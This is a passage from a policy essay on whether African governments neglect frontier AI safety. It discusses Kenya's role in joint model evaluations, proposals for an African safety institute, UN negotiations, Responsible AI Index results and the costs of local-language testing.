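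Kabogo and Thigo's claim that Kenya "is leading efforts" to test models for bias is hard to reconcile with how the work was divided. Singapore's institute ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. Of the four members that contributed substantially to the design of the third test without leading it, only Kenya has no recorded model run. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to repeat the test or reuse its materials. Judging by the public record, Kenya could not check a new model's Kiswahili safeguards without asking someone else to run the test.

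Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over the computers, data and model access it needs. Across twelve African evaluation projects, they found that control of the design alone never gave African participants more than partial independence. They concede that this result is partly built into their definitions, because they count the ability to run a test as part of independence. Their study also relies on documents, so a model run may have happened without being recorded. Canada, a rich country, also has no recorded run in any of the three tests, and its institute and Kenya's may both have chosen to specialise in language work.

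The missing capacity might not be very expensive, at least for simple tests. The three models named in the first two exercises are open-weight, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run them. South African university researchers built and tested a collection of more than 115,000 tweets in five southern African languages without dedicated funding, using their own machines and some paid cloud services. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, needed only about 20 hours on high-end processors for a speech recognition study. Neither project examined dangerous capabilities, which are much harder to test. But a government that can pay for a small team could afford to rerun the Kiswahili prompts on each new open-weight model.

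Money alone would not give African evaluators access to closed models before release, because that requires the developer's consent, which none of the African projects in the study had. African evaluators therefore produce their evidence too late to affect the decision to release a model, though it can still inform users and regulators.

Kenya's membership of the Network gives it some influence over what the tests contain, but very little over which models are tested, how they are scored or what follows from the results. This is a real but narrow exception to the second premise. It does not extend to the AU's other members, because Kenya represents only itself in the Network and has no evident mandate to speak for them. In 2026 the Network completed its first good-practice guide, which is for outside evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open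 questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists accompanying papers by the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France, but none by Kenya's.

### Proposals for an African institution

Two groups of researchers want a regional body to fill the gap. In May 2025, Wiaterek and colleagues proposed that the Africa AI Council's temporary working group on safety should lead to a permanent task force. The working group would settle a common African position and represent the Council abroad. The task force would check whether models in use meet safety standards and support national units as they appeared. Wiaterek and colleagues argued that a shared body would be quicker and cheaper than dozens of national ones, and suggested building on existing centres such as the ILINA Program and the Wits MIND Institute. They also wrote of Africa's "exclusion" from the Network, which is accurate enough for the other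 54 AU members, but Kenya had been a founding member for six months.

Segun and colleagues proposed an African AI Safety Institute three months later, as part of a five-point plan. The other points were a policy centred on the human rights of the most vulnerable, public education about AI, an early warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages, and a yearly AU forum on safety and security. The language tests would address the weakness that the Network's exercises exposed. An institute with its own computers could also choose its own subjects, which Kenya's team apparently cannot do.

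Neither proposal appears to have produced an institution. The Council still has no dedicated safety group, and none of the twelve projects that Adan and colleagues studied combines a permanent team, a long mandate and its own computing power. Kenya has put effort into training instead. In December 2025 Thigo opened an AI capacity-building centre at a Kenyan university, and the centre joined a UN-supported network of similar centres in July 2026 (JKUAT (2026)). Adan and colleagues suggest a cheaper reform that would not require a new body: each participant in a joint test would run models itself and lead at least one part. The Network's members could adopt this at their next exercise.

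### The United Nations route

Every African state has a seat at the United Nations. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024, led to a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts. Zambia and Sweden co-facilitated the negotiations on the compact, although Orwongo (2026), in *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*, credits Kenya with Zambia's role.

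Kenya led the effort behind a resolution that the UN Environment Assembly adopted in December 2025, which Orwongo calls the first global one to link AI governance with environmental sustainability. The AU lists this subject among its four classes of risk. Kenya's seat and leading role were enough to put it on the agenda, but Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates forced the removal of references to AI's use of water and energy, which were central to the AU's concern.

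The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and took up both agendas. In interviews republished by allAfrica (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the scientific panel, warned that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, a co-chair of the Dialogue, said that developing countries feared being left behind for good. *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (Spiniello, 2026) describes the wider problem as one in which formal participation is broad but control over infrastructure, agendas and concepts is concentrated. It presents the AU's Strategy as a way for African states to coordinate their positions before negotiations reach their final stages. It is unclear whether the AU brought a common position to Geneva, beyond the statements of individual delegates such as South Africa's.

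In its submission to the Dialogue, the African Observatory asks for a global fund for computing power in developing countries, firm human rights-based limits on AI, and travel money for poorer participants. The Observatory takes safety to mean building resilience into society as well as into AI systems, for example by preparing existing emergency services for harms that AI makes worse. That would help against both disinformation campaigns and engineered pathogens.

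The Observatory also wants the UN's scientific panel to gather evidence region by region, including on safety and testing. This would give African governments a source outside the Network. But the panel reviews research and does not run a testing laboratory, so it would still need others to run tests in African languages.

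## Whether African governments neglect frontier risk, and whether they should attend to it

The third premise is that attention to frontier safety comes at the expense of more urgent African needs. This can only be true of governments that give frontier safety some attention, and African governments seem to give it very little, judging by the Global Index on Responsible AI and Iluobe and Selvan's reading of official speeches and strategies. Neither source measures attention to frontier safety alone.

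### What the Index measures

The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, produces the Index. Its main funders are Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry, according to the Center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). The Center is close to the policies it assesses, since its head, Rachel Adams, was a lead drafter of the Strategy. Several of its staff also co-wrote the paper by Segun and colleagues, so that paper's analysis of the Index is not independent.

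The first edition of the index, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024), relied on one researcher in each of 138 countries. Each answered 1,862 questions, 98 for each of 19 areas such as gender equality, public procurement and data protection. They recorded three kinds of evidence: government frameworks (laws, policies, strategies and guidelines), government actions, and the work of universities, companies and civil society.

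For each of three kinds of evidence, the team scored a country from 0 to 100 in every area and averaged the results. They adjusted the three averages with coefficients based on World Bank and Freedom House ratings of the rule of law, corruption, freedom of expression and similar matters, then combined them using fixed weights. Two countries with identical AI policies could therefore get different scores if one had weaker courts. The Index does not measure whether the AI systems in a country meet the standards, or what technology companies do there.

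The Center changed much of this for the second edition, published in July 2026.

| | 2024 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 138, of which 41 African | 135, of which 39 African |
| Period of the evidence | 1 November 2021 to 1 November 2023 | 1 November 2023 to 30 September 2025 |
| Subjects | 19 areas in three groups | Five groups: public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion, labour and skills, trust and safety |
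| Kinds of evidence | Government frameworks, government actions, non-state activity | AI policy and its implementation, civil society engagement, enabling conditions |

None of the 19 areas in the first edition was specifically about dangerous capabilities or loss of control. The closest was "safety, accuracy and reliability", where a guideline on the accuracy of hospital software would presumably count as much as a plan to test whether models can help with weapons. The closest in the second edition is the trust and safety group, which is also much broader than frontier safety, so a government could do well in either edition without having considered frontier models.

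### The African results

Segun and colleagues report that only 11 of the 41 African countries measured (26.8 per cent) showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability, a low share for such a broad category. But the evidence stops on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, so it cannot show how African governments responded to the summits.

The most widely reported African result of 2026 was Nigeria's. TechCabal's *Nigeria becomes Africa’s highest-ranked country for Responsible AI* gives its score as 45.93 out of 100 and its rank as 38th, up from 80th in 2024. Nigeria's earlier score was about 7, according to ITEdgeNews' *Nigeria tops Africa in responsible AI governance, strengthening digital economy ambitions*. The two scores are not comparable, because the Center regrouped the subjects, changed the kinds of evidence and distinguished more clearly between adopting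 a policy and carrying it out. The change in rank is better evidence of improvement, since the new method applied to every country, but a new method can happen to favour a particular country's strengths.

Nigeria did adopt relevant policies in the meantime. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress* reports that the Center praised a 2025 national strategy that promotes AI literacy, a large training programme, and data protection rules with extra safeguards for children. These are achievements in responsible AI, but they have little to do with frontier safety.

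A better way to compare the editions is to count the subjects that governments' policies cover. In the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the average for countries of the Global South rises from 2.5 subjects to 4.7. The announcement gives no separate African figure for safety, but it does give one for binding law. The Center found 170 cases in which an African country's policies covered one of the subjects it counts. Only 21 per cent of these were legally enforceable, compared with 58 per cent in the Global North. That is about 36 enforceable cases across 39 African countries. Africa's average score was 22, the lowest of any region, against a world average of 35.

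### What governments say about AI

Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten African governments and the AU issued between 2023 and 2026. They also rated national AI strategies and the AU's strategy for tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and depth of detail.

Every strategy received a "high" rating for emphasis on development. Nigeria's strategy ties AI to the goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda's aims to make the country a continental hub. For safety, Morocco and Nigeria were rated high, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda and the AU medium-high, and South Africa medium. The others, Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia, were rated low.

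The safety category covers ethics, governance and risk management in general, so a high rating does not show interest in frontier safety. Nigeria's strategy has a formal framework for assessing and classifying risks. Kenya's strategy discusses job losses, the power of large platforms and "data colonialism", the extraction of a country's data by foreign firms. Iluobe and Selvan found that safety in the strategies and speeches mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Morocco went furthest in discussing the risks of advanced AI.

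The study has several weaknesses. Thirty-five statements from eleven sources is only about three each, and Iluobe and Selvan left some material out because of language barriers. The ratings are their own judgement, and they report no check on whether other readers would agree. They give the number of countries with strategies as twelve but list thirteen. Their text also groups Ethiopia with countries that concentrate on adoption, although they rate its strategy medium-high for safety. (Its speeches got a low rating, which may explain the difference.)

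Their finding that governments largely ignore "structural" risks also depends on how they classify concerns, since Kenya's worries about data colonialism and platform power seem structural too. The finding is more convincing for frontier safety in the narrow sense, because the AU's own classes of risk omit weapons and loss of control.

A country can perform relatively well on responsible AI without giving much attention to safety. Egypt and Benin score above the world average in the 2026 Index, but Iluobe and Selvan rate both countries' strategies low on safety.

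African governments neglect frontier risk, if neglect means saying and doing little about it. They may not be unusual in this. Iluobe and Selvan did not study governments elsewhere, and they accept that putting adoption before governance is common outside Africa too.

### Whether safety can wait

The case for waiting starts from shortages of basic services. Ireri and colleagues report that fewer than half of Africans have electricity that works all or most of the time. Sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of what the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal health coverage. A health ministry facing that shortage has good reason to hire nurses before people to test AI models.

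Iluobe and Selvan cite a more sweeping version from the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who argued that Africa should not be talking about AI while it lacks ordinary electricity. That would rule out AI strategies as well as AI safety. African governments have already rejected the argument against strategies by adopting them, and a government that is buying AI for its clinics can't use a lack of electricity as a reason not to check what it buys.

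Iluobe and Selvan mainly reply that many of the harms have already arrived. Segun and colleagues describe how altered audio clips and automated accounts inflamed ethnic tensions around Kenya's 2022 election. They also describe an attempt to influence Ghana's presidential election with comments and articles generated by ChatGPT, which OpenAI reported after banning the accounts involved. These examples are good evidence against the view that all AI safety can wait, but they are much weaker support for work on engineered pathogens or loss of control, because they are deployment harms, even where a frontier developer made the tool.

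Another reply is that early choices are hard to reverse, because changing course becomes expensive once a government has signed contracts, built infrastructure around one supplier and adopted other countries' standards. This is plausible, although Iluobe and Selvan do not measure it. It applies more strongly to long contracts than to safety tests, which have to change as models do. The same difficulty is also a reason for governments to be careful about setting up a permanent institution around today's understanding of the risks.

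Lack of money does not explain every failure, either. The Global Center on AI Governance found credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 of the 135 countries, and documented uses of AI that it considers unacceptable in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda. Ugandan police credited facial recognition cameras with helping them track down and arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists feared that the cameras would be used against dissent. A government that pays for AI surveillance has chosen to spend that money, and would spend less by showing restraint. Kenya's case also shows that a seat in the Network does not guarantee careful use of AI at home.

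### Whether frontier safety displaces other work

There is little sign that African governments have diverted resources from other needs to frontier safety. They barely mention the subject, so they are unlikely to be spending much on it. Outside government, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town depends on the same Canadian and British funders as the Index, so competition for money is possible there. But according to the Global Center on AI Governance, which helps run the Hub, a major part of the Hub's current work is on AI-related harms to women and girls, so some of the money raised for "AI safety" is paying for work on deployment harms.

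Displacement is more plausible in international policy. The Center found that safety and security was one of the fastest-growing areas of AI governance, but much of the activity concerned technical safeguards. Only 49 of the 135 countries had policies on misinformation and violence that AI makes easier. This is consistent with the third premise but doesn't prove it, because technical safeguards can include ordinary reliability and cybersecurity, and governments might have neglected misinformation anyway.

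Orembo worries that countries could successfully coordinate around a definition of AI safety that leaves out the harms most common in Africa, many of which build up slowly. At the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva, Secretary-General António Guterres argued that when countries align on how to test AI, measure its risks and assign responsibility, safety travels with the technology. Orembo objects that this assumes countries already agree on what safety is. The session on safety was about making national rules compatible, so it gave delegates little occasion to discuss which harms the rules should cover.

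However, her remedy includes more testing of frontier models, by African institutions that can evaluate imported systems, contribute their own test questions and collect evidence from the civil society groups that often notice harms first. She praises Kenya's communications regulator for setting up a "sandbox", a scheme for supervising new AI applications, but says that it needs more technical capacity. Her criticism therefore supports changing what safety work covers, and gives African governments no reason to stay out of that work.

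### African routes to severe harm

Ireri and colleagues argue that some severe risks are African concerns. They divide a risk into a hazard (the source of danger), a vulnerability (the weakness that lets the danger cause harm) and exposure (the point where the two meet). They illustrate the role of local conditions with the World Health Organization's malaria eradication campaign of the 1950s and 1960s, which used much the same methods everywhere. It succeeded in many regions but failed in Africa, where health systems were weaker and the affected areas were large.

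They believe tests of frontier models can fail for the same reason. A model that is safe in a well-staffed hospital with reliable power may be dangerous in a clinic where nobody has time to check its advice. The failure can then spread, because weak services often depend on one another.

One example from Ireri and colleagues is ethnic incitement in places where few people are online. Suppose a political faction in Kenya used a frontier model to write large amounts of it, adapted to local grievances, and radio, text messages and word of mouth carried it to people who could not check it. Ireri and colleagues would count the resulting harm as a severe AI risk if it was large enough, came suddenly and would not have reached that scale without frontier AI. Hundreds of deaths or grave injuries within weeks would be large enough, as would thousands over months. Their economic threshold is 5 per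 cent of gross domestic product. For Kenya, whose economy is about $130 billion, that would be $6.5 billion, or roughly two-thirds of its foreign reserves.

Violence after an election could be large and sudden enough to meet the threshold. Côte d'Ivoire's crisis of 2010, which Ireri and colleagues use as a benchmark, killed at least 3,000 people in five months. AI's role would be much harder to establish, because the Ivorian crisis reached that scale without AI. An evaluator would have to show that the model changed the outcome by making incitement much faster, cheaper or more persuasive. Ireri and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of their routes is to reach the threshold, so they show that these routes deserve study, but not that they are probable.

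The incitement case belongs to both frontier safety and deployment harms. A laboratory can test whether a model will write incitement in Kiswahili, but whether that material leads to killing depends on radio stations, social media companies, the police and politicians.

Whether faulty medical advice from AI counts as a frontier risk can depend on how quickly it causes harm. Two grave injuries at each of 1,000 clinics would cross the threshold if they happened within a few months, but probably not if they were spread over ten years. A health ministry would want to catch the error in both cases, and the same test in the local language might well catch it.

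The Kiswahili results from the Network's 2025 language test are the best measurements relevant to this argument. They support the claim that a model that is safe in English may not be safe in other languages. But the test covered only one African language, and it measured the models' answers rather than any resulting harm.

The argument for separate African tests is weakest for loss of control. Ireri and colleagues conclude that there is no distinctively African way for an AI system to develop the wrong goals, because developers everywhere use much the same training methods and model designs. African conditions may still reveal a hidden fault, since a model is more likely to misbehave in situations unlike those it was trained on. But African governments can rely on foreign research for much of the work on loss of control, and would add most by testing models on African languages, clinics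 and local conflicts, which foreign laboratories know less about.

### What attention would cost

The third premise is strongest if safety work is expensive. Ireri and colleagues put the equipment for running a mid-sized open model at $4,500 to $9,000, and for a large one at $40,000 to $300,000 or more, second-hand. They estimate that access to closed models could cost a project $6,000 a month. That looks high, because the 50 million tokens (fragments of words) in their example would cost $500 at the price they quote, $10 per million. Even a $300,000 machine would cost 0.6 per cent of the $50 million that the Gates Foundation and OpenAI have promised for AI in African clinics.

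Skilled people are harder to find than machines. Ireri and colleagues suggest that AI specialists, who could be abroad, estimate what a model can do, while African health officials, biosecurity experts and conflict analysts estimate what would happen if someone misused it locally. Governments already employ some of these people, though AI work would take time from their other duties. A small programme of this kind would take few resources from electricity or health. A full national institute in every country would be much harder to justify.

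Ireri and colleagues also recommend that African governments' AI policies and laws require testing in proportion to the risk. allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026) reports that Kenya and Ethiopia have tabled draft AI laws. This gives both governments an early opportunity to require suppliers to show test results in local languages before a public hospital or school buys their system. Such a rule would address both everyday errors and some frontier risks, and the supplier could bear most of the cost.
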